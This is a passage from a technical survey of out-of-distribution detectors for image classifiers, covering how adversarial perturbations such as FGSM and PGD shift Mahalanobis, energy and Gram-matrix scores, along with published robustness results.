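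Detection is worse on small networks. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, Müller and Hein's normalized score still missed 72.9% of OOD images on a ResNet-18, but only 18.6% on a small vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of images. Fort and colleagues' strong result in 2021 also came from a large pretrained network.

To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (*One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. More accurate classifiers were not always better at OOD detection, contrary to a common assumption. Accuracy and OOD detection rose together only among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which scores about 76%. Most of those networks had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked pictures), which lowers accuracy. Above 76%,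 the rank correlation was slightly negative, but at −0.08 it was so weak that there was effectively no relationship.

The averages combine very different results for different detectors. Modern training recipes that blend images compress the feature space, so in-distribution and OOD images overlap more. This hurt scores that depend on the output or on particular activation patterns the most. Scores based on feature geometry and statistics stayed comparatively stable, and Gram matrices barely declined. No detector was best on every network. In 2021, Haroush and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that no single test can be the most powerful against every alternative when the OOD data are unknown.

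## Why small input changes can move the score

A feature-statistics detector computes its score only from the network's features, so a change to the pixels can move the score only by changing the features. By the chain rule, how fast the score changes with the pixels depends on how fast the score changes with the features and how fast the features change with the pixels.

### The gradient of the Mahalanobis score

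Let $c$ be the class whose mean is nearest to picture $x$, and let $u = \phi(x) - \mu_c$ be the gap between the picture's features and that mean. The score is $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u$. Because $\Sigma^{-1}$ is symmetric, a small change $du$ in the gap changes the score by $2u^\top \Sigma^{-1} du$. The class mean is a stored constant, so the gap changes only when the features do, and $du = J(x)\,dx$. Here $J(x)$ is the *Jacobian*, a table with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value, whose entries give the rate at which that feature rises with that pixel value. Putting the two together gives

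$$\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = 2\,J(x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to low-variance directions, as it does in the score itself, and $J(x)^\top$ maps the result back to pixel values. With 512 features and 3,072 pixel values, the Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries, but it never has to be written out. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the whole product in one backward pass. The formula fails only where two class means are tied for nearest, and an attacker who takes many steps finds the nearest class again at each step.

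Lee and colleagues computed this same gradient in 2018 as part of their detector. Before scoring a picture, the detector takes one small sign step that lowers the picture's distance to the nearest class, which tends to separate in-distribution pictures from OOD ones. With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN as the OOD data, this step raised the AUROC of the final-layer score from 93.9% to 98.3%. An attacker disguises an OOD picture by taking steps in the same direction, so a detector with this preprocessing already contains most of the code for the attack.

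### How far a small cap reaches

For a small change $\delta$, the score moves by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g = \nabla_x S(x)$. Under a cap of $\varepsilon$ per pixel value, the attacker's best move is the fast gradient sign step. The largest change in the score is then

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

which is the cap times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived this estimate for a classifier's loss, and the same algebra holds for any differentiable score. They stressed that the contributions of a calculated change add up, whereas those of random noise mostly cancel.

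For example, suppose a detector uses a single linear feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weight vector has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in size, so each has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data. The image's feature value starts 2 units from the mean, or four standard deviations, so its squared distance measured in standard deviations is 16.

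Changing each of the $d$ inputs by at most 1/255 can move the feature by up to $\frac{1}{255} \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}/255$. For a CIFAR picture with 3,072 inputs, this is about 0.22. For the enlarged pictures that Fort used, which have 442,368 inputs, it is 2.61, more than enough to move the feature to the mean. Randomly raising or lowering each input by 1/255 would typically move the feature by only about 0.004, whatever the number of inputs.

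| Inputs | Largest shift of the feature | Reachable range of the squared distance | First-order estimate of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.22 | 12.7 to 19.7 | 12.5 to 19.5 |
| 442,368 | 2.61 | 0 to 85 | −26 to 58 |

The first-order estimate is close for the small picture but badly wrong for the large one. There it gives a negative lower end, which is impossible for a squared distance, and an upper end of 58 when the true value is 85. The error arises because the estimate is linear in the feature, while the score is quadratic. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also warned that higher-order terms can matter, though the first-order term dominated in their experiments on classifiers. An attacker who uses PGD doesn't need the estimate to be accurate.

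If the feature follows a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 3.84 on the squared distance gives a false alarm rate of 5%. At that threshold, no change within the cap can stop the small picture from being flagged, but the large one can pass. Input size matters in the same way when the attacker tries to get an in-distribution picture flagged. A picture that starts exactly at the mean can reach a squared distance of only 0.19 with 3,072 inputs, but 27 with 442,368.

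Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes add up. They expected the effect to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming that the typical weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of the number of inputs, because engineers normally initialize networks with smaller weights when there are more inputs. This keeps the length of the weight vector roughly constant, as in the example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for untrained networks. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training and faded only with stronger regularization, meaning a heavier penalty on large gradients.

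### What the linear example leaves out

The comparison between the two picture sizes assumes that the weight vector has length 1 at both. Enlarging a CIFAR picture to 384 by 384 pixels turns each original pixel into a block of 144. If the network only averaged each block, every weight would be 1/144 of the original one, and the cap would move the feature by the same 0.22. The attacker gains from the larger size only to the extent that the network responds to detail finer than the original pixels. Fort's measurements, covered with the direct attacks below, suggest that a real network does.

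A real score also adds up hundreds of terms, and any change to the pixels moves all the features together. To raise the score, an attacker only needs to push the features outward along a few directions, preferably ones with little variance. If a feature's standard deviation were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the shift of 0.22 would be more than four standard deviations. To lower the score, the attacker has to shrink many terms at once, and a change that shrinks one may enlarge another. This suggests that lowering the score is harder, although only experiments can show by how much.

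The picture format also limits which changes are possible. A black pixel cannot get darker, and saving the picture erases any change of less than half a brightness level. Goodfellow and colleagues made the related point that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the sensor's precision. The example also simplifies by treating the feature as a weighted sum of the pixels, which is not true of features in a real network.

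### Aiming for a chosen score

Pushing the score up or down as far as possible is not the only option. To aim for a target $\tau$, an attacker minimizes the squared gap between score and target:

$$L(\delta) = \big(S(x+\delta) - \tau\big)^2, \qquad \nabla_\delta L = 2\big(S(x+\delta) - \tau\big)\,\nabla_x S(x+\delta)$$

The bracket in the gradient is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low, so small steps down this gradient always move the score towards the target. A sign step discards the size of the bracket, so the attacker has to shrink the steps near the target to avoid jumping back and forth across it.

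In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, a target of 14 requires the feature to move 0.13 units towards the mean. The attacker can do this by changing about 1,800 of the pixel values by one brightness level each.

If the score is continuous, an attacker who has reached two scores can also reach any score between them. Every picture on the straight line between the two altered pictures is also within the budget, and the score takes every intermediate value somewhere along that line. The attacker can find the target score by repeatedly halving the segment that contains it. Rounding to whole brightness levels leaves gaps between the achievable scores, but these are usually tiny because there are thousands of pixel values to adjust.

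An "arbitrary" score is more sensibly read as any value within the reachable range than as any number at all. The Mahalanobis score cannot take every value, because a squared distance is never negative and, since pixel values are bounded, a continuous score has a maximum over all valid pictures. By the argument above, an attacker who has found the two ends of a continuous score's range can reach any value between them. Many claims of successful attacks mean only that the attacker can put the score on either side of the threshold.

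Being able to set the score to a chosen value does not imply being able to move it across the threshold, or vice versa. In the small-picture example, the attacker can choose any distance from 12.7 to 19.7. They cannot get below a threshold of 3.84, but they can reach either side of a threshold of 15. A plain accept-or-flag decision depends only on which side the score falls. The exact value matters if an operator also records the scores, because an implausibly low distance might attract attention, and an attacker would then prefer a typical one.

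### Steps that have no useful gradient

Several detectors use operations whose derivative is zero or undefined for some inputs. The p-value method of Haroush and colleagues counts how many held-out pictures look at least as unusual as the new one. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves that count the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count jumps. The Gram-matrix detector of Sastry and Oore gives a deviation of zero to any entry inside its stored range, and it switches to a different set of ranges when the predicted class changes. Where the derivative is zero, an attacker who applies the chain rule gets a gradient of zero, which doesn't show how to change the picture.

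The score can still change, and an earlier stage of the same detector can often give the attacker the missing signal for how to change it. Lowering the test statistic behind the p-value can only lower the OOD score or leave it unchanged, so the attacker can work on the statistic and ignore the counting. If the statistic itself includes counts, the attacker can replace their steps with a fitted smooth curve when computing gradients. Against the Gram-matrix detector, the attacker can push the entries themselves towards or away from the edges of their ranges. In each case, the attacker uses the real detector, with all its steps, to check whether the altered picture succeeds.

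The preprocessing in Lee and colleagues' detector does little to hinder an attacker who uses gradients. It replaces the picture $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x S(x))$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014, but $\hat{x}$ also contains $x$ itself. Away from the jumps in the sign function, a small change to $x$ therefore moves $\hat{x}$ by the same amount, and the gradient passes through the preprocessing unchanged. The gradient leaves out only the effect of the sign flipping at some pixels as the picture changes.

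Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues defeated all the state-of-the-art classifier defences that relied on masked gradients, by using differentiable networks to reconstruct approximate gradients. So if a detector withstands a gradient attack only because its gradient is zero, small input changes may still be able to move its score a long way.

### Different pictures with the same features

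An attacker can move the score by following gradients. The attack is also easier because information is lost both when the network turns an image into features and when the detector turns those features into a number.

A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give many different pictures the same or nearly the same features. That alone would not help an attacker, since the matching pictures might look nothing like the one the attacker has to disguise. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a match is often available very close by. They started with a source picture $x_s$ and a guide picture $x_g$ of something else, and searched for a slightly altered source whose features at a chosen layer resemble the guide's:

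$$\min_{x'} \big\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_g)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

When the changes were capped at 10/255, they were barely perceptible. In a test on 100 pairs with Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, the network never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the objective doesn't include labels. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in the layer just before the output. For the other five networks tested, the figure was between 72% and 91%. Sabour and colleagues also compared the altered features with those of real pictures near the guide, using a local Gaussian model and a comparison of directions, and found that they were inliers by both measures.

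Sabour and colleagues did not test OOD detectors, but their results have clear consequences for OOD detection. If the source is a mailbox and the guide is a stop sign, a detector that reads only the matched layer receives features much like those of a stop sign. The nearest-neighbour result is a particular problem for detectors that measure distance to stored training pictures.

An approximate match may not be enough for the Mahalanobis score, though. The objective above minimizes ordinary distance, which weights all directions equally. If a gap of 0.1 remains in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.01, it adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. An attacker who knows the covariance would do better to minimize the Mahalanobis distance directly. The match was also specific to one layer of one network. Pictures reconstructed from lower layers still resembled the source, which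 is why later attacks try to match several layers. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually didn't assign them to the guide's class.

### Different features with the same score

The detector compresses more drastically, reducing hundreds of features to one number. For a single class, all features at the same Mahalanobis distance lie on the surface of an ellipsoid around the class mean. In the earlier example with mean (2, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 2), (2, −2), (10, 0) and (−6, 0) all have a squared distance of 16. With 512 features, the surface has 511 dimensions. An attacker has to satisfy only one equation to reach a particular score, compared with 512 to copy a particular picture's features.

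A detector can give different kinds of unusual input the same score and still do its job, which is only to sort inputs into two groups. But an operator can't tell from that score how an input is unusual. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that Mahalanobis and energy detectors on CIFAR-10 networks gave heavily overlapping scores to several kinds of OOD input, including CIFAR pictures attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The detectors still separated each kind from in-distribution pictures well, but working out which kind a picture belonged to was much harder.

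Energy scores lose information differently. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) analyses the last layer of a classifier, which turns the features $h$ into logits $W^\top h$ (plus a constant for each class, which doesn't matter here). If two pictures' features differ by a vector $v$ with $W^\top v = 0$, their logits are identical, and so are their energy scores. Such vectors form the *null space* of the layer. With 128 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 118 dimensions.

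If the covariance matrix is invertible, features with the same Mahalanobis score lie on an ellipsoid. Because an ellipsoid is bounded, features that move far enough in any direction eventually get a high score. The energy score stays exactly the same however far features move along the null space. An attacker therefore can't change the energy score by moving features in those directions, but can change the Mahalanobis score that way.

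The energy can change very little even when the features move outside the null space. Isaac-Medina and colleagues showed that the logits change least when this movement is along the direction of the smallest *singular value* of $W$, the smallest factor by which the layer stretches a vector outside the null space. They describe this as the reverse of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' problem of finding the largest change in output from a small change in input.

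Their remedies are an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer, and a training penalty that enlarges the smallest singular value. For VOS, a method that trains an energy-based detector on synthetic outliers, the two together reduced the share of OOD pictures accepted at a 5% false alarm rate from 33.7% to 28.2% with CIFAR-10 as the training data. Reducing the features to ten raised that share to 37.6%. The explanation is also incomplete, because with or without the extra layer, ten logits can capture at most ten directions in the original 128 features, so changes along at least 118 directions still don't affect the energy score. The gain probably comes from the way training reshapes the features.

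These experiments used ordinary OOD images, so they did not test resistance to attacks. Making the energy more sensitive to the features might make it easier to manipulate, because larger singular values tend to mean larger gradients.

### Failures with no attacker

The features may lack the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs even before anyone alters the picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of a position paper, argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its training classes from each other, not for learning what separates them from everything else. A detector that checks whether the features are unusual is therefore not testing whether the picture comes from a different source.

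In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of only 53.7%. An attacker would therefore need to alter a dog image very little for the detector to accept it.

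Li and colleagues divide the errors on larger networks into two main parts. To estimate how much information is missing, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to both in-distribution and OOD features. They call the oracle's errors irreducible. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, these errors exceeded 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of objects outside the ImageNet classes. The word "irreducible" is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers might retain information that the last layer has lost.

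The other part comes from information that is present but the detector can't isolate. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average over four ImageNet networks. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset hurt with others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will be can't choose them in advance. This part of the argument seems the stronger one. It also applies to attacks, because an attacker can change the score by moving an input's features along directions that add to the distance without helping detection.

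One obvious fix, combining feature and logit scores, helped on only some datasets. Another, training on example outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar objects under altered conditions by more than ten percentage points. A third, adding a "none of these" class, worked only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that some apparent failures come from correctable mistakes in building the benchmark. In one test on scanned documents, the supposed OOD class was memos, which the network had seen in training and whose features had gone into the detector's statistics. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained. Such leaks do not explain the failures on standard benchmarks, however. Balachandran's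 test for them was positive for only one of 24 common dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair. In clean settings, a classifier given the OOD labels could still use the network's responses to distinguish OOD inputs far better than any detector without the labels, which agrees with Li and colleagues.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate account for networks trained on a single kind of picture, such as X-rays. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another, and the paper proves that an ideally compressed network would discard that fact. Real networks compress less, but a detector built on a network trained on medical images still had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits.

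One proposed remedy is to use the features of a general pretrained network to check whether a picture is of the right kind before running the usual detector. The pretrained features alone had an FPR95 of 0.9% on pictures of the wrong kind but 79.7% on new classes of the right kind, so the second stage is still necessary. The filter helps with pictures of the wrong kind, such as digits among X-rays, but would do little about new classes of the right kind, such as dogs among cats. An attacker can also follow the filter's gradient, because it is a nearest-neighbour score computed from a network's features.

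## Detecting attacks that target only the classifier

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score in 2018 partly as a defence against attacks on the classifier. When such an attack makes a network label a cat as a dog, people still see a cat, and the picture's features may not quite match those of either class. A detector that detects this mismatch could flag the picture without information about the attack.

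### The 2018 results

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet and a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They attacked the test pictures with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). BIM is much like PGD. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and CW balances the size of the change against the classifier's loss.

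They used the full detector, with weighted layers and preprocessing. They fitted the layer weights on attacked, unmodified and randomly noised versions of 10% of the test pictures, and tested on the rest. In the easier test, the fitting data included examples of the attack being tested. In the harder test, the only attacked pictures in the fitting data came from FGSM, so the detector had not seen the other three attacks. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet, here the probability that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random unmodified one.

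| Attack | CIFAR-10, same attack in fitting | CIFAR-10, only FGSM in fitting | CIFAR-100, same attack | CIFAR-100, only FGSM | SVHN, same attack | SVHN, only FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 85.3% | 82.0% | 95.7% | 72.2% |
| CW | 95.8% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86.7% |

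These were strong results for the time. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector reached 95.8% against CW, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. Its advantage on BIM was larger in the harder test, where the fitting data contained only FGSM images. An older detector that combined the density of training features with the softmax probability fell from 82.3% to 16.2%, while the Mahalanobis detector lost less than a percentage point. The Mahalanobis detector lost more on DeepFool, particularly on SVHN.

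The attacks were not equally effective. The CIFAR-10 ResNet still classified 24% of the images attacked with FGSM correctly. The largest pixel change averaged 0.25 for FGSM and 0.36 for DeepFool, but Lee and colleagues don't state the scale, so these figures can't be compared with a budget such as 8/255.

The more serious limitation is that all four attacks ignored the detector. Researchers already knew in 2017 that this mattered. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) introduced an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, and Carlini and Wagner published a paper the same year on bypassing ten detection methods. Kamoi and Kobayashi cite that paper in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) when they describe several earlier feature-based detectors as relatively easy to bypass. Lee and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's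 paper as their source for the CW attack, but ran the attack only against the classifier.

### A test of 16 detectors

In 2024 Lorenz and colleagues ran a broader test with much worse results. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that changes one patch of the image. On ResNet-50, every attack succeeded on at least 93% of images. They ran 16 post-hoc detectors on the attacked images. The table gives the AUROC on ResNet-50 for three of the detectors.

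| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Gram matrices | 0.07% | 59.67% | 55.04% |

The Relative Mahalanobis score reached 95.23% against PGD. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis scores have even partial success, and they include FGSM among the attacks these scores detect. The plain Mahalanobis score reached 52.93% against FGSM, which is too close to chance to support that claim.

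They also tested a 200-class ImageNet classifier and a Swin-T, a small vision transformer. They list identical detection results for the two, although the networks and datasets differ, so at least one set of results must be wrong.

An AUROC of 0.07% means the attacked picture scores higher than the real one in only 7 of 10,000 pairs, so the order is almost perfectly reversed. At a threshold that accepts 95% of real pictures, the Gram-matrix detector accepted every attacked picture, to within the rounding of the published figure.

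The score is therefore very informative. Reversing its sign, so that it flags pictures that look too typical, would give 99.93%, but the reversed score would do worse than chance against FGSM and DeepFool. Flagging both very high and very low scores would avoid this problem, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for a score in between.

Detectors that measure confidence show this reversal because PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss after the label has changed, which usually makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class. A detector that uses only the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.12% on the same pictures. It is less clear why detectors based on Gram matrices, which compare channel pairings with those of the predicted class, fail in the same way. On the CIFAR networks their reversal was milder, with AUROCs of 22.5% and 17.1%.

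### Why overshooting gives an attack away

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020), whereas PGD in its usual form takes all its steps, even if an early one has already changed the label. At each step, DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one and moves the image the shortest distance to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), attackers in practice enlarge the total change by about 2% after the last step to make sure that the image is past the boundary.

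A simple model shows how this affects the Mahalanobis score. Suppose a network has 512 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and two classes differ only in the first feature, where their means are 6 apart. The squared distance of unmodified pictures from their class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An attack that stops at the boundary leaves the picture 3 units from both means in the first feature. That feature then contributes 9 to the squared distance instead of an average of 1, so the average score rises only to 520. The score separates attacked pictures from unmodified ones with an AUROC of about 57%.

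Suppose another attack moves the first feature all the way to the mean of the wrong class and shifts each of the other 511 features by half a standard deviation. The first feature then adds nothing to the distance, but the shifts in the others add 511 × 0.25, or about 128, which brings the average score to 639 and the AUROC to about 99%. The AUROC is this high even though no single feature has moved very far and the one that determines the label looks normal.

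Real networks have a similar split between the features that determine the label and the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the directions in the 512-dimensional final feature space of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by how much the training pictures vary along them. A classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the nine directions with the most variance, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% accurate using the other 503. Yet pictures attacked with FGSM were more spread out than real pictures even along directions with little variance, where the Mahalanobis score weights deviations heavily. The same directions matter for ordinary OOD detection. With SVHN as the OOD data, the 503 directions alone gave an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the full score and 88.1% for the top nine.

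The movement that exposes the attack therefore appears to be mostly a by-product. Changing the label requires movement in a few directions, and the attacker gains little from movement in the others. A classifier-only attack doesn't limit this extra movement because it ignores the detector's score. An attacker who knows the covariance matrix can try to suppress the extra movement.

Direct measurements also support the idea that PGD overshoots. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that iterative attacks moved features significantly farther than random noise did, and that the attacked images ended up slightly farther from the decision boundary than natural images.

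FGSM has the same pixel budget as PGD, but on ResNet-50 the Mahalanobis score hardly detected it. This is probably because FGSM takes one step along a gradient that soon becomes out of date, which moves the final features less than PGD's many steps, each with a recomputed gradient. Detection depends on how far the attack moves the features, which the pixel budget doesn't measure.

### Detectors with opposite blind spots

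An image near the decision boundary should be easier to detect by its low confidence than by its features. Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski's test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet fits this expectation (*Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, 2023). The table shows each detector's AUROC, again for attacks that did not target the detector.

| Attack | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, layer ensemble | Nearest neighbours | Combination of 15 scores |
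|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.8% | 86.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| FGSM | 68.7% | 73.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% | 93.0% |
| CW | 80.8% | 65.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 88.0% |
| DeepFool | 79.8% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 83.9% |

The softmax probability is worst at detecting PGD attacks, which the layer ensemble detects almost perfectly. The softmax does fairly well on DeepFool, but the ensemble is near chance. The ensemble is also much better than the last layer at detecting FGSM, which suggests that earlier layers pick up noise that has little effect on the final features.

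Walkowiak and colleagues usually kept the confidence in the wrong class above 95%, so the DeepFool and CW pictures were not exactly at the boundary. But with only two classes in contention, 95% confidence requires a logit lead of just 2.9, compared with 6.9 for 99.9%. A manipulated picture with 95% confidence can therefore still be easy to tell from a real picture with 99.9%.

The layer ensemble is Lee and colleagues' detector. It reached 91.6% on DeepFool in 2018 but only 52.7% in the implementation tested here, even though its fitting data again included examples of the attack. Part of the difference may come from the attacks. Lee and colleagues' DeepFool pictures had a larger average peak change than their FGSM pictures, which may have made them unusually conspicuous.

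Walkowiak and colleagues' own detector uses a small trained neural network to combine 15 scores, which come from applying three kinds of detector to five summaries of the features. It performed best on every attack in the table, though its lead over the softmax probability on DeepFool was only about four percentage points. Like the layer ensemble, it has to be fitted on examples of the attack.

*ADDMU* (2022) describes the same weakness in detectors of adversarial text. Leading detectors caught examples in which the top two classes had similar probabilities, but often missed those in which the wrong class was far more probable. Tests with ordinary attacks had not revealed this because those attacks mostly stopped near the decision boundary. The paper's attack exposes the weakness by searching until the probability of the wrong class passes a chosen threshold.

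### What robustness should mean

Lorenz and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for classifier-only attacks and "robust OOD detection" for attacks on the detector. Their benchmark measures only the first. They also propose four levels of evaluation for detectors:

1. Use strong attacks such as PGD, with settings that don't weaken them.
2. Test on more demanding networks and data than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet.
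3. Develop a strategy for countering the attack, since attackers have often broken new defences quickly.
4. Try to make the method fail, using adaptive attacks and OOD inputs that an attacker has altered to look in-distribution.

The experiments by Lorenz and colleagues cover the first two levels. They include the fourth for completeness but don't believe that OOD detectors must withstand adaptive attacks. This view is reasonable, since engineers install these detectors mainly to catch natural changes in the data, and Lorenz and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around any defence. A requirement that no detector meets doesn't help an engineer choose between detectors, while a standard set of ready-made attacks at least makes them comparable. However, they also conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to adversarial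 examples, which is hard to reconcile with treating adaptive attacks as optional.

Security researchers set a stricter standard, which is that a detector should withstand attacks designed to fool it. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues called the detectors' susceptibility to adversarial examples "a violation of their purpose". If that purpose is to protect a system from inputs it can't handle, someone who wants to get such an input accepted has a strong reason to study the detector. A high AUROC against attacks that ignore the detector is very weak evidence that it would stop that person.

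The security argument is the stronger one wherever an attacker can learn about the detector, and it implies that failing a classifier-only test is more informative than passing one. If a detector misses pictures from a standard attack, anyone who can run that attack can defeat it. A success, such as the Mahalanobis score's 99.95% against PGD, may depend entirely on a by-product that the attacker had no reason to remove. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, that result means the detector raised false alarms on nearly every attacked picture.

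Researchers still often study adversarial robustness and OOD detection separately, according to *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025). The paper cites earlier work in which making a classifier more robust tended to weaken its OOD detection.

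## Direct attacks on the Mahalanobis score

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) showed in *Better the Devil you Know* that when a detector uses only the network's output, an ordinary attack on the classifier can get an OOD picture accepted without using the detector. They ran PGD for at least 100 steps on pictures from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes to make a CIFAR-10 classifier assign each picture to a randomly chosen class. A detector based on the top probability gives the resulting confident predictions low OOD scores.

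One of their two detectors was ODIN, which slightly alters each picture and softens the softmax before taking the top probability. At a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unmodified pictures from every OOD dataset. With a budget of 8/255, it missed between 69% and 82% of the attacked photographs and handwritten digits, and with 16/255 it missed at least 97%. The other detector used a classifier trained to spread its probabilities evenly over synthetic outliers. It never missed more than 47.5% of the attacked pictures, and removing the budget didn't bring the figure close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this network's gradients were uninformative, so the attack may have stalled where a better one could succeed.

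This shortcut is less reliable against the Mahalanobis score, because an image can get a confident prediction and still have unusual features, so the attacker has to reduce the distance itself. Lee and colleagues tried this on their own detector in 2018, generating images by minimizing the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, either in the last feature layer or at the end of every ResNet block. The images looked like random noise, and the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than three other detectors did, so Lee and colleagues called it robust and credited its input preprocessing. But beating three other detectors is a weak test of robustness. The search may have been too weak, or its objective may have left out part of the detector, such as the layer weights or the preprocessing.

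### Attacking the weighted layers

In 2020 Chen and colleagues attacked the weighted combination of layers. The detector's logistic regression turns the combined score $S_{\text{ens}}(x)$ into a probability that the picture is OOD,

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{ens}}(x) + b)}}$$

where $b$ is a fitted constant. The attack uses PGD to increase $-\log(1-q)$ for an in-distribution picture and $-\log q$ for an OOD picture. The gradients are

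$$\nabla_x\big[-\log(1-q)\big] = q\,\nabla_x S_{\text{ens}}, \qquad \nabla_x\big[-\log q\big] = -(1-q)\,\nabla_x S_{\text{ens}}$$

Since $q$ and $1-q$ are positive and PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, each step is the same as a step directly up or down the combined score. The attacker needs the layer weights because they determine how much each layer contributes to the gradient.

Chen and colleagues attacked DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), using ten steps of size 1/255. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, averaged over six OOD datasets.

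| In-distribution data | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.29% | 70.45% | 26.37% | 8.27% | 7.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.53% | 32.54% | 5.90% | 1.27% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.85% | 17.92% | – | – | – |

The traffic-sign result at 1/255 is worse than its AUROC of 70% suggests. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked signs, the detector also accepted 100% of the attacked OOD pictures, after rounding. Enough signs had very high scores that accepting 95% of them required a threshold too lenient to reject the OOD pictures.

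These figures come from attacks on both in-distribution and OOD images. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) repeats a point made by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, that attacking both at once effectively doubles the budget. An AUROC of 32.54% at 1/255 is therefore not directly comparable to a result at 1/255 where the attack changes only the OOD images.

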